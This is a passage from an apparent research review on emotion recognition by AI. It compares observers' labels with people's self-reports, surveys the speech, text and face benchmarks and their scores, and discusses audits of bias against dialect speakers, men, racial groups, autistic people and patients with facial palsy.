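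Observers often added gratitude where the writer had only been polite, and they added "desire" even more freely. In 91% of the messages that either side labelled with desire, only an observer had used the label. Customers called many of these messages neutral. Observers probably relied on phrases such as "I want", but a customer asking for a refund may not think of wanting one as an emotion.

This would be a serious error for an assistant, because users ask for something in nearly every message. A recogniser trained on the observers' labels would classify these ordinary requests as desire.

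Observers mostly missed admiration, fear and relief. For each of these emotions, more than 70% of the messages given that label got it only from the participant. Missing relief is particularly unfortunate because people tend to feel it when a problem goes away. The observers tended to see gratitude where participants reported relief. Relief also had one of the lowest scores among the social media posts, for both people and language models. The numbers here are small, though, since the three observers used "relief" only 13 times in total across 838 messages.

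Mild irritation was also easy to miss. Labat and colleagues measured the overlap between a participant's label and an observer's label by dividing the number of messages with both labels by the number with at least one. Participants' annoyance overlapped 15% with observers' annoyance and almost as much, 12%, with observers' "neutral". Participants' and observers' anger overlapped somewhat more, at 23%.

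The experiment differs from real use. The customers had nothing at stake, and some may have labelled how the customer in the scenario would feel rather than how they felt themselves. About a quarter strongly suspected or knew that they were talking to a person. Most participants were in their late teens or early twenties, and the chats predate ChatGPT, so people may write differently to today's assistants. These differences could change how often each emotion appears, but they are less likely to change the observers' habit of labelling "thank you" as gratitude and a request as desire.

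### How far to trust the person's own report

All of these comparisons use the person's own label as the standard, but that label can be wrong too. People forget what they felt, misreport it to look better, and may not have the right word for it. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from errors in the self-reports.

Carelessness and random error do lower the scores, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much. If the outside labels contained no random error and the self-reports had reliability q, then

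observed correlation = true correlation × √q

Koch and colleagues used a single question for each feeling, which they acknowledge is less precise than using several. If only half of the variation in the contentment ratings was real (q = 0.5), the observed correlation of 0.37 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.52. For the true correlation to be 0.8, q would have to be 0.21, so almost four-fifths of the variation in the ratings would be noise. Noisy self-reports can therefore explain part of the gap, but they would have to be extremely unreliable to explain most of it.

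The social media experiment allows a similar check. Two of the researchers read every post and flagged 9.2% of the authors' labels as ones they could not reasonably justify from the content. At their average recall and precision, the language models would match 50 of every 100 author labels and add about 82 of their own, for an F1 of 0.43. Even if nine of those 100 author labels were mistakes and the models had missed all nine, deleting them would raise F1 only to 0.45. The researchers kept the flagged labels because a label that looks wrong to a reader may still describe what the author felt.

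Some posts were up to a year old, so people may have misremembered how they felt when they wrote them. Tak and Gratch note that people asked to recall their feelings tend to remember intense or long-lasting ones, and may struggle to report a mixture or sequence of emotions. But forgetting can't explain the worst results, because they came from the *MuSE* speakers, who rated themselves right after speaking.

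Self-presentation can raise or lower the agreement between outside labels and self-reports. For example, an annoyed customer may write "no problem at all!" and then say in the company's survey that everything was fine. The observer's label and the self-report would agree, but both would be wrong. Comparisons with self-reports can therefore make a recogniser look more accurate than it is, especially if the company that replied to the customer also runs the survey.

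People can seem to lack the right words for their feelings partly because forms restrict their answers. In the customer-service experiment, participants sometimes chose "emotion label not found" for their own messages, while observers never did. In *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by randomly assigning people to a church, a shopping mall or a park in Malmö, Sweden. 153 people went in person and 739 watched a video of the place. Before and after, everyone rated 20 feelings on a standard scale and described their feelings in five short phrases.

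The researchers then trained models to predict which place each person had been assigned to, using either the ratings or the phrases. Because the assignment was random, a measure that can predict the place probably reflects an effect of the place. For people who had watched a video, the best models scored 0.72 with ratings and 0.74 with phrases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For people who had visited in person, the same phrase model scored 0.67, while the rating model scored 0.39, worse than chance.

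People's phrases may have described the place instead of their feelings. The phrase model still scored at least 0.65 after the researchers removed words that revealed the place, although subtler clues could have survived. The rating scale was also at a disadvantage because it includes feelings such as "inspired" and "nervous" but not calm, which is a likely effect of a church or a park. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed list of ratings misses some of what people feel. It doesn't show that observers' labels are better than self-reports, because the phrases were self-reports too.

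Outside readers can sometimes extract information that people's ratings leave out. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) had people write about the past two weeks and fill in a questionnaire on depression, then fill it in again three weeks later. Human raters scored the emotional tone of the writing. Their scores predicted changes in depressive symptoms even after the researchers accounted for each person's current mood and symptoms, and AI tools did as well as the raters. So a reader who disagrees with someone's mood rating isn't necessarily mistaken. But the study checked the scores against people's own later questionnaire answers, so it can't show that readers know people's feelings better than those people do themselves.

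### What self-reports can settle

How conclusive a self-report is depends on what the label is meant to measure. If a developer wants to predict whether users would say they are satisfied, the users' answers are the standard by definition, and a recogniser's output is wrong when it differs from them. If the developer wants to know what users felt, self-reports are the best evidence available but not proof. When an observer labels a message "angry" and its writer says they were calm, no bodily measure can show who is right in that single case.

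Disagreements across hundreds of messages are more informative than a single disagreement, because poor memory and careless answers should produce scattered errors. The mismatches in the customer-service chats seem instead to have followed the wording of the messages. That pattern could also appear if people understood the labels differently, though this is more plausible for "desire" than for "gratitude".

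A self-report also can't show that an answer was good. A user may truthfully report being delighted with a spreadsheet formula before noticing that its totals are wrong.

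## Benchmark tests of emotion recognisers

Developers can rarely ask the people in their data how they felt, so they mostly test recognisers on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of examples, usually labelled by observers, that was not used to train the recogniser. The score is how often the recogniser's output matches the labels.

### Three datasets and their raters

The standard text dataset is *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a collection of Reddit comments. The standard speech dataset is *MSP-Podcast*, and *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes its final version. For faces, *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) is widely used.

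| | *GoEmotions* | *MSP-Podcast* 2.0 | *AffectNet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Reddit comments | Podcast clips (409 hours) | Photographs from web searches |
| Labelled items | 58,009 | 267,905 | About 450,000 |
| Raters per item | 3 or 5 | At least 5 | 1, or 2 for 36,000 images |
| Agreement | Kappa from 0.10 (grief) to 0.75 (gratitude) | Kappa 0.41 | Two raters chose the same label for 61% of images |

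The *GoEmotions* raters, 82 English speakers from India, saw each comment without the surrounding discussion. At least three raters chose the same label for only 31% of comments. Demszky and colleagues then deleted any label that only one rater had chosen for a comment, which left 7% of comments with no label. They dropped these comments from both the training and test sets, so the benchmark leaves out the comments raters disagreed about most.

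Busso and colleagues first used online crowd workers to label *MSP-Podcast*. In 2021 they noticed signs of bots, and some batches came back with every clip labelled "happy". They discarded 44,968 annotations and switched to students, who eventually supplied two-thirds of all annotations. Each student received a weekly report on how well they agreed with the others. Those who agreed too little had to re-label clips they had labelled differently from their colleagues, and then saw the colleagues' answers. Agreement between annotators (kappa) is now 0.41, compared with the 0.23 that *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives for an earlier release. Much of the gain probably comes from removing careless work, although the retraining also taught students with unusual but reasonable readings to give the more common label.

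Each podcast clip is labelled with the emotion that got the most votes from raters, but 48,180 clips (18%) have no winner. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) still used these clips to help train the system that won a contest to predict valence, activation and dominance. *SHALA-LLM* trains not on a single winning emotion but on the share of raters who chose each one. Raters could also type their own word when no option fitted, and "confused" was one of the words they typed most often. The main list of emotions doesn't include confusion, though a developer would want to know when a user is confused.

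For *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "furious young lady" in six languages. Annotators labelled 12% of the images from searches for anger as angry and 30% as happy. The images labelled by two annotators became the test set, although the two disagreed on 39% of them. When they disagreed, the researchers used the label that matched the search phrase. If neither matched, they picked one at random, which they did for about 28% of the test set.

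### Scores in 2025 and 2026

On *GoEmotions*, the original program had an average F1 of 0.46 in 2020, and *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports 0.55 for a later one. Coarser labels are easier to assign, and sorting comments into just positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral gave an average F1 of 0.69 in 2020.

For speech, the main public contest was a challenge at the Interspeech conference in 2025. Entrants labelled podcast clips with one of eight emotions. The organisers kept the correct labels secret and used equal numbers of clips for each emotion, so guessing would score 12.5%. The winner, *MEDUSA* (2025), combined 14 models and labelled 43.2% of the clips correctly. Other entries scored nearly as well. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) beat more than 95% of submissions with an F1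 just above 0.4. The organisers report that systems combining audio with text did well (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*).

General-purpose models can score far higher on easier material. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, which accepts sound as well as text. The model scored 90.7% on eNTERFACE'05, a set of scripted recordings, but only 54% to 61% on dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Even the 90.7% is weak evidence that the model detected emotion from the sound, because the scripts were written to express each emotion and the model scored 81% to 85% from the transcripts alone. On *Friends*, it did slightly worse with the audio than without it.

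Scores for the same model can also differ greatly between papers. On ESD, a collection of acted English and Chinese speech, *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, while *Beyond Semantic Dominance* (2026) reports 26.5%. The two teams may have used different prompts, answer options or recordings. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites an estimate that nobody can reproduce the results of 81% of papers using the *IEMOCAP* recordings, mainly because the recordings have no standard split into training and test sets.

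Some models may have memorised the benchmarks used to test them. Hume AI reported in a Hugging Face post on its VoiceEQ benchmark that several models reproduced known errors in the official transcripts of public benchmarks and filled in words that testers had masked in the audio. This evidence concerns transcription, but the emotion datasets are also public, so models could have memorised them too.

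### Predicting the raters

When the same group of raters labels both the training data and the test data, a recogniser scores higher if it reproduces their habits. If the raters tend to hear fast talkers as angry, for example, a recogniser that labels fast talkers as angry will score higher. This could explain why the recognisers that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on *MSP-Podcast* matched observers' labels fairly well but matched the speakers' own reports much less well.

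Most podcast speech is neutral, so Busso and colleagues used earlier recognisers to find clips that were likely to be emotional. They made one test set without this step. Their best program had an average F1 of 0.21 on that set, compared with 0.30 on the ordinary test set, and a CCC for valence of 0.55, compared with 0.72. Nobody preselects an assistant's users for strong emotion, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well recognisers would work on them.

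But the program isn't to blame for all of that drop. Raters agreed much less about the valence of the unselected clips, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 compared with 0.57. Disagreement puts a ceiling on every score, because a different set of raters would have produced different test labels. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, a program that knew exactly what raters in general would say could still correlate with the average of n raters at only

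√(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

With five raters, and alpha as an estimate of r, the ceiling is about 0.93 for the ordinary test set and 0.77 for the unselected one. The program therefore reached 77% of the ceiling on the first and 71% on the second, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw scores.

Accuracy on emotion categories also has a ceiling, which can make a program look better than people. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would call a clip neutral, 30% would call it sad, and the label is the majority vote of five. The vote is neutral 84% of the time, so a program that always answers "neutral" for such clips scores 84%. A human rater, who says "sad" 30% of the time, matches the vote only 64% of the time. The program scores 20 points higher because it always gives the most common answer, and it may be no better than the human at judging what the speaker feels.

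### Moving to another dataset

None of these three datasets contains people talking to an assistant, so a developer who uses them needs the recogniser to work on new material too. Peng and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of HuBERT, a speech model, using recordings from six datasets. It was right on 80% of the ESD test recordings. On two acted datasets it was not trained on, it scored 34% and 53%.

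In Peng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Omni reached 71% and 88% on those two datasets without further training. Large general models may therefore perform much better when the source of the recordings changes, although their original training may have included public recordings like these.

Some of the loss comes from the raters, who don't all use emotion words in the same way. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* compared the *IEMOCAP* and *MSP-Podcast* raters and found that the two groups differed in where they placed "angry" relative to "neutral" on the valence and activation scales. A program can learn one group's meaning of "angry" perfectly and still score lower against the other group's labels.

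A small amount of labelled data from a new source helps a recogniser work on that source. Demszky and colleagues took a program trained on *GoEmotions* and gave it 100 or 200 labelled examples from another source, such as tweets or people's accounts of emotional events. This program did significantly better than one trained on those examples alone. Once most of the new dataset was available for training, training on *GoEmotions* first made little difference.

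### When the words and the tone conflict

An annoyed customer can say "that's fine" in a tone that conveys the opposite. A voice assistant most needs to recognise tone in cases like this, since a transcript would be enough for many other messages.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, gave models recordings of actors saying neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest from the audio alone, at 34.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0%, but fell to 19.8% when it also received the emotionally neutral transcript, apparently because it gave the words more weight than the tone of voice.

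Chen and colleagues also tested the models on sarcastic and ironic speech. The models scored between 36% and 43%, while a program that always gave the most common label would have scored 39%. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model scored above 23%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 33%.

Peng and colleagues built a test made up entirely of clips in which the words conflict with the tone of voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote lines to suit different situations, such as "I love it. Another spreadsheet." for a gloomy employee, and a speech synthesiser spoke them. Twelve people then removed the clips whose tone was unclear, leaving 378. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 35% on these and HuBERT scored 33%. Peng and colleagues compare such scores with the 75% to 80% achieved on ordinary benchmarks and attribute the gap to the conflict between words and tone.

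This explanation is doubtful for HuBERT, because it did almost as badly (34%) on one of the unfamiliar datasets with no deliberate conflict. It is more convincing for Qwen2.5-Omni, which got 71% on that dataset. *Beyond Semantic Dominance* found a similar gap in spontaneous human speech, where Qwen2.5-Omni was right 68% of the time when words and tone agreed and 24% when they conflicted. Tone was detectable in the synthetic conflicts, since a program that Peng and colleagues designed to process sound and words separately reached 59% on them.

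Everyday conflict between words and voice seems to reduce accuracy less than deliberate sarcasm does. Jing and Laban estimated valence, activation and dominance separately from the words and from the voice, and scored the conflict as the distance between the two estimates. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score raised gpt-audio-1.5's odds of error by 15% to 25%, depending on the dataset. On *Friends*, that would raise an error rate of 42% to about 45%.

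Jing and Laban attribute the extra errors to the difficulty of combining two channels that disagree. Their results for unscripted opinion videos fit this explanation poorly, because errors rose by about the same amount when the model received only the transcript and so had no tone to conflict with the words. The score may partly identify remarks that are hard to label even without such a conflict.

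According to Hume AI's post on VoiceEQ, some of the newer voice models that the company tested still relied largely on the transcript. In the post's example, a bank's voice agent asks a customer whether they recognise a suspicious payment. A confident "yes" and a hesitant one look identical in writing, and many of the models missed the difference.

### Single words in text

Text recognisers can rely on single words. The *GoEmotions* model did best on gratitude (F1 of 0.86), amusement (0.80) and love (0.78), each of which has an obvious marker word ("thanks", "lol" and "love"). It did badly on annoyance (0.34), disappointment (0.28) and relief (0.15). Rarity explains some of these low scores, since the model had few examples of relief to learn from, but annoyance was common.

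This evidence is circumstantial, because Demszky and colleagues didn't swap single words to see whether the label changed. The raters also agreed most about gratitude and amusement, so the program may have copied the raters' reliance on the same words. Either way, the pattern resembles that in the customer-service chats, where observers readily labelled thanks but often missed relief and mild annoyance.

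### The same stories under different measures

The way a researcher adds up emotion scores can change the result, even with the same texts and software. Ryan Sangbaek Kim's *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes an analysis of 351,734 stories about relationships, published in *Acta Psychologica*, that tested whether more complex stories are also more emotional.

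Kim first measured emotion by the absolute value of net valence, in which positive and negative sentences cancel out. The other two measures remove the signs before combining the scores. Mean absolute valence is the average of the absolute scores, and root-mean-square valence is the square root of the average squared score. The middle column below shows each measure for an invented story whose two sentences score +0.9 and −0.7, with net valence calculated as an average.

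| Measure of emotion | Score for the invented story | Correlation with complexity in the 351,734 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Size of net valence | 0.10 | −0.061 |
| Mean absolute valence | 0.80 | 0.186 |
| Root-mean-square valence | 0.81 | 0.220 |

Complex stories are very slightly less emotional by the first measure and somewhat more emotional by the other two. All three correlations are small, as Kim stresses, and the strongest explains less than 5% of the variation. The results don't really contradict one another, because net valence measures whether a story is positive or negative overall, while the other two measure how much emotional language it contains. It would be a mistake to call all three "emotional intensity" and report whichever came first.

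The stories come from online support communities, as Kim explains in *How Emotional Discrepancy Stopped Looking Like Error*, a post about an earlier study of the stories. That study rated the strength of the emotional language from 0 to 10, and the rating's correlation with complexity was 0.009, according to Research Communities by Springer Nature. This is puzzling because the rating ignored whether the emotion was positive or negative, so it might have been expected to behave like the last two measures. A different way of scoring complexity could also be responsible. PsyPost's *A new study mapped 350000 relationship stories* notes that Kim did not try to guess the writers' inner feelings, so none of these figures can show which measure comes closest to those feelings.

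The choice also matters for rewards. The message "I love the layout, but every total is wrong" could get a net valence near zero, the same as "sort these by date". A developer who rewarded net valence would then treat a mixed review as no reaction.

### Where programs match human observers

The podcast labels allow a rough comparison between programs and people. If two raters' scores correlate at r, one rater's scores correlate with the average of n others at

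r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

With five other listeners, this gives about 0.71 for valence and 0.62 for activation on the ordinary test set. The best program that Busso and colleagues trained scored 0.72 on both by CCC, a stricter measure. So a program already predicts how pleasant or excited an English-speaking podcaster sounds to a group of listeners at least as well as one of those listeners does. On the unselected clips the program leads by more, 0.55 to 0.37 for valence, mainly because single raters are so inconsistent there.

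Naming the emotion is harder for programs. On the test set with equal numbers of eight emotions, the raters' kappa was 0.51, meaning that two raters chose the same emotion for roughly 57% of clips. The winning entry in the 2025 challenge agreed with the raters' vote on 43% of clips in an early version of that set. The comparison is slightly biased in people's favour because the set includes only clips where one emotion won the vote, but people were probably still ahead.

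*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found that language models labelled the emotions in social media posts closer to the writers' own labels than human readers did. Machines had therefore matched ordinary readers on at least one kind of material by 2024.

Training models specifically for tasks involving emotion in speech can close most of the gap between them and people. *EmoS* (2026) tested models on ten such tasks, on which people averaged 84.8%. GPT-4o-Audio averaged 54.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6%. Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 36.5% to 80.6% after this kind of training, and beat people on four of the ten tasks. The gain may be smaller outside the benchmark if the training closely resembled the test.

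## Audits of who gets misread

A recogniser with a good average score can still perform poorly for some users. One that is right 80% of the time overall could be right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another group half its size. A group audit is a test for such gaps, done by running the same recogniser on material from two groups and comparing its error rates.

Audits for anger usually measure the false positive rate, the share of messages without anger that the recogniser labels angry. This rate is more informative than a count of "angry" labels because one group may have more reason to be angry.

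An auditor needs a reference label for each message to count errors, and the choice of reference can decide the result. Suppose two groups each write 100 calm messages. Raters mistake 5 of the first group's messages and 20 of the second group's for angry, and a recogniser copies the raters perfectly. Its false positive rate for anger is zero for both groups if the audit uses the raters' labels, but 5% for the first group and 20% for the second if it uses what the writers say they felt.

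If a recogniser labels one group angry more often, the group may be angrier, its members may express the same feelings differently (for instance, by swearing when they are cheerful), or the recogniser may misread messages that a competent reader would understand. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different responses. Better labels can fix a misreading, but they can't recover a feeling that someone didn't express.

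### Tweets in African American Vernacular English

The most detailed recent audit of text is *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, by Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025). They scored 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area for features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In AAVE, for example, "I be out every Friday" describes a habit. They then had people label 875 of the tweets for seven emotions. About half of these tweets were dense in AAVE features, and the rest represented general American English.

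Only three annotators, all African American and fluent in AAVE, decided the reference labels for the AAVE tweets. The whole pool of annotators, most of whom didn't speak AAVE, labelled the other tweets.

SpanEmo, a popular recogniser, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on general American English and 60% on AAVE. The three other models that performed well also found false anger more than twice as often in AAVE. The ratio was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 2.8, although its false positive rate averaged only 12%. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets, although its average miss rate was only 9%. SpanEmo's rates were high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if its score reached just 0.05. A stricter cut-off would lower both rates and might change the ratio between them.

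Profanity seems to be part of the cause. Dorn and colleagues estimated how strongly each dialect feature predicted each person's and model's labels. For the n-word, which AAVE speakers often use in a neutral or friendly way, the average effect was 0.17 for the fluent annotators, 0.29 for the other annotators and 0.20 for the models. For expressions such as "random-ass bar", it was 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24. These averages include only statistically significant effects, so the smaller differences may not mean much. But the explanation is plausible, because AAVE speakers may embellish a sentence to entertain, as in the paper's example of turning "Get out of bed" into "Get your lazy behind out of bed".

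Annotators fluent in AAVE marked more anger in AAVE tweets than annotators who didn't speak it, and more of every other emotion except disgust, which the non-speakers marked more often. The two groups also disagreed about which tweets were angry. On joy, anger and disgust, the models agreed more with the non-speakers. These results are more complicated than outsiders seeing too much anger in AAVE and models copying them.

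The reference labels for the AAVE tweets came from few annotators, two for 76% of the tweets and one for the rest, compared with an average of 3.4 for the other tweets. Labelling mistakes can inflate a false positive rate, because a recogniser that correctly detects anger is marked wrong if the annotators missed it. However, this is unlikely to explain the gap. SpanEmo detected 91% of the angry tweets overall, so mislabelling could raise its false positive rate from 25% to 60% only if more than half of the AAVE tweets labelled as not angry were actually angry. The fluent annotators also agreed well on anger, with a kappa of 0.71. They marked more anger than the other annotators did, so using different annotators for the two sets probably made the gap look smaller.

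The more serious limits concern how far the result generalises. Three people can't represent all speakers of a dialect, and four of the annotators also wrote the paper. The tweets come from one city between 2010 and 2014. Slang has changed since, and newer models may do better. The annotators judged what the tweets expressed, so the audit doesn't measure what the writers felt.

Dorn and colleagues also matched the full set of tweets to census data. Recognisers tended to detect more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. Those tweets had no reference labels, so the correlation can't show how much of this pattern is recogniser error.

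### Men's posts and women's smiles

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested emotion recognisers on 1.7 million English posts from TalkLife, where people tag each post with their mood, and used those tags as the reference labels. The recognisers made more errors on men's posts than on women's. In all 18 comparisons of positive and negative posts, they mistook one for the other significantly more often when the writer was a man. Nine language models showed the same pattern, although that part was exploratory and left out the large commercial models.

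Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how far these errors would distort a comparison between groups. If a recogniser has an error rate of e for women and e + Δ for men, a group of women will appear more emotional than an equally emotional group of men by

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

This averaged 24% across the recognisers for "excited" but only 4% for "annoyed". A reward based on such labels would therefore be lower when an assistant excites a man than when it excites a woman.

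Human readers made the same kind of error. In an older dataset, people described events that had made them feel a given emotion, and readers guessed the emotion with the word for it removed. Readers were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. A recogniser trained on readers' labels could reproduce this gap, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Simple tools that count emotion words also did worse on men's posts, which suggests that the men expressed less of their emotion in obvious words.

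Chen and Joo (2021) provide evidence that recognisers learn such habits from labels in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*. They used software to identify faces with the same movements, then compared how annotators had labelled them. Among *AffectNet* photographs showing both raised cheeks and raised lip corners, annotators had labelled 86% of the women happy but only 78% of the men. Two other collections of web photographs showed similar gaps, and in all three, annotators were more likely to label men angry than women. Two laboratory collections, which experts usually vet, showed no significant gap.

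Chen and Joo then trained a recogniser on one of the web collections and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36% of each sex were happy. It labelled 39% of the women and 33% of the men happy. After they changed some of the training labels so that the same facial movements were equally likely to count as happy in women and men, the figures were 37% and 36%.

Their argument that annotators caused all of this has a gap. The software was about equally accurate for both sexes, but it was wrong about each facial movement in 11% to 14% of photographs. If women smile more often in web photographs, a detected smile is more likely to be real on a woman's face, and annotators could be correct to label more of the women happy. This might account for a few percentage points of the difference. Whatever the cause, the recogniser had learned to use a person's sex to predict happiness.

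Annotators also tended to label younger people as happy more often than older people, though the size of the difference varied between collections. According to *Emotion Processing in Late Adulthood*, some studies find that people read emotions better in faces from their own age group, while others find that younger faces are easier for everyone. Most of the photographs in such research show younger adults.

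### Race and faces

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018), the best-known early audit of facial emotion recognition, tested two commercial recognisers on photographs of professional basketball players. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's recogniser scored them as three times as contemptuous, according to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. When Rhue compared players who were smiling to the same degree, Face++ still consistently scored Black players as angrier. Microsoft's recogniser scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but that gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

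In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) took faces that two newer recognisers had labelled with a negative emotion and checked how many were smiling. Observers of the photographs had sorted the faces into seven racial groups. Of the faces labelled negative, 23% of white faces were smiling, compared with 33% of Black faces, 35% of Indian faces, 36% of East Asian faces and 38% of Southeast Asian faces. The shares for Latino and Middle Eastern faces did not differ significantly from the share for white faces.

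These shares are not false positive rates, because they depend partly on how often each group smiles in the collection. A group with more smiling faces gives a recogniser more chances to get one wrong. A fairer comparison would use the share of each group's smiling faces that received a negative label. The auditors also judged who was smiling, and a smile doesn't establish that someone is happy. Still, a program that labels a visible smile "angry" has misdescribed the expression, whatever the person felt.

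The racial gaps are better established than their cause. Khan and Stinson found that only 4% of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. But *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023), which used AffectNet among other collections, varied the racial mix of the training data and concluded that balance alone couldn't remove other problems, such as annotators' bias. Chen and Joo found no evidence that annotators' "happy" labels were biased by race, although most of the faces in their collections were white.

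### Voices

Audits of voice recognisers have found gaps between women and men, but no stable pattern in them. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on matching dialogue in English, Japanese and German. For each emotion, it compared the share of women's and men's clips that a model recognised, then averaged the differences. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with audio, the average gap in English was 12.5 percentage points from speech alone and 5.8 when the model also received a transcript. In German, the transcript increased the gap from 8.6 to 10.1 points.

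Much of this may be noise, because the averages ignore which sex did better and so chance differences can't cancel out. The English test had 960 clips divided among seven emotions and two sexes, or roughly 70 for each combination. With so few, a model with a 50% chance of recognising any clip, whatever the speaker's sex, would still show an average gap of nearly 7 points. A developer also can't tell from the averages whether a model is worse at reading women or men.

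A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. Ultravox had the smallest overall gap between the sexes from speech alone, but it was right only 25% of the time. Pang and colleagues also tried penalising a model for unequal errors during training. A strong fixed penalty halved the average gap, from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but mostly by making the model less accurate for everyone. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 29%. A penalty that adjusted during training narrowed the gap less, to 4.3 points, but raised accuracy to 54%.

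*CO-VADA* (2025) found that the gap between the sexes in the share of emotions recognised was largest for happiness, at 0.38, and that a method designed to reduce bias lowered it only to 0.37. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) tested recognisers moved between datasets. One method scored 74% on men's anger and 71% on women's in one set of results, but 58% and 70% in another. A company therefore can't assume that an audit on one dataset will hold for its own users.

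There is less evidence on age and language. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) had 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 act out emotions in Danish and English. They found no significant differences by age or language, but a study this small could easily miss substantial ones. Comparing languages also doesn't test the effect of accent, since a recogniser could handle both Danish and English well and still misread English spoken with a strong Danish accent.

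### Autistic people and people with facial palsy

Some groups move their faces differently when expressing the same emotion. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They mapped every recording onto the same computer-generated face so that face shape wouldn't affect the comparison. When posing anger, the autistic participants used their mouths more and their eyebrows less than the non-autistic participants did. Their smiles were less exaggerated and didn't reach the eyes. A recogniser that treats raised cheeks as a sign of happiness would probably underrate such smiles.

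These expressions were posed, so the study can't show how autistic people's faces move when they feel an emotion. But the review *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* reports that non-autistic observers often describe autistic people's spontaneous expressions as odd, stilted or mechanical. Labels from such observers would pass their unfamiliarity with these expressions on to a recogniser.

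Self-reports are a less reliable reference here too. The autistic participants scored much higher on a test of alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. When a recogniser's output doesn't match a person's own report, the report may therefore sometimes be wrong.

Software can have trouble even measuring facial movements. *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) found that a detector trained on adults did significantly worse on autistic children than the study's baseline model. Children's faces also differ from adults', so this result can't separate the effect of autism from that of age.

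Facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, is a clearer case because it changes what a face can show, regardless of what the person feels. People often see negative emotion in patients even when the patients are smiling, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes an experiment on 45 patients' expressions of six emotions. A recogniser was right 24% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, and 67% of the time after training on patients' faces.

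The patients' faces still contained usable information, so most of the initial failure came from the recogniser. But accuracy after training was 72% for mild palsy and 62% for severe palsy, so the palsy probably also removed some of the expression.

### Which designs can tell the differences apart

Audits without a reference label can't separate real differences from errors. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) used software to label the faces in a very large collection of web images. Men were overrepresented among the faces labeled angry, and women among those labeled happy. People may post more pictures of angry men, or photographers may ask women to smile more often. The software may also have learned the habits that Chen and Joo found in annotators.

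An auditor can also change only the person's stated group. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and swapped the gender, changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". Any systematic change in the labels must then come from the model. They compared how often six models gave each of 26 emotions to men and to women. Only four of the 155 differences they could test were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, and none of the four involved GPT-5-mini. However, the test compared totals, so it would miss changes in individual descriptions that cancelled out.

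This result is compatible with the finding that recognisers misread men's posts. Those recognisers weren't given the writers' gender, so their errors must have come from what the men wrote or how they wrote it. A swap test can't detect such errors because it keeps the writing the same. It would also miss a recogniser that labels AAVE as angry without being given the writer's race.

| Design | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
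|---|---|---|
| Count machine labels by group (*Unmasking LAION-5B*) | Only the recogniser | Whether feeling, expression or error explains the gap |
| Compare labels with self-reports (Smirnov and colleagues) | Reported feeling | Whether the feeling was hard to see or the recogniser missed it |
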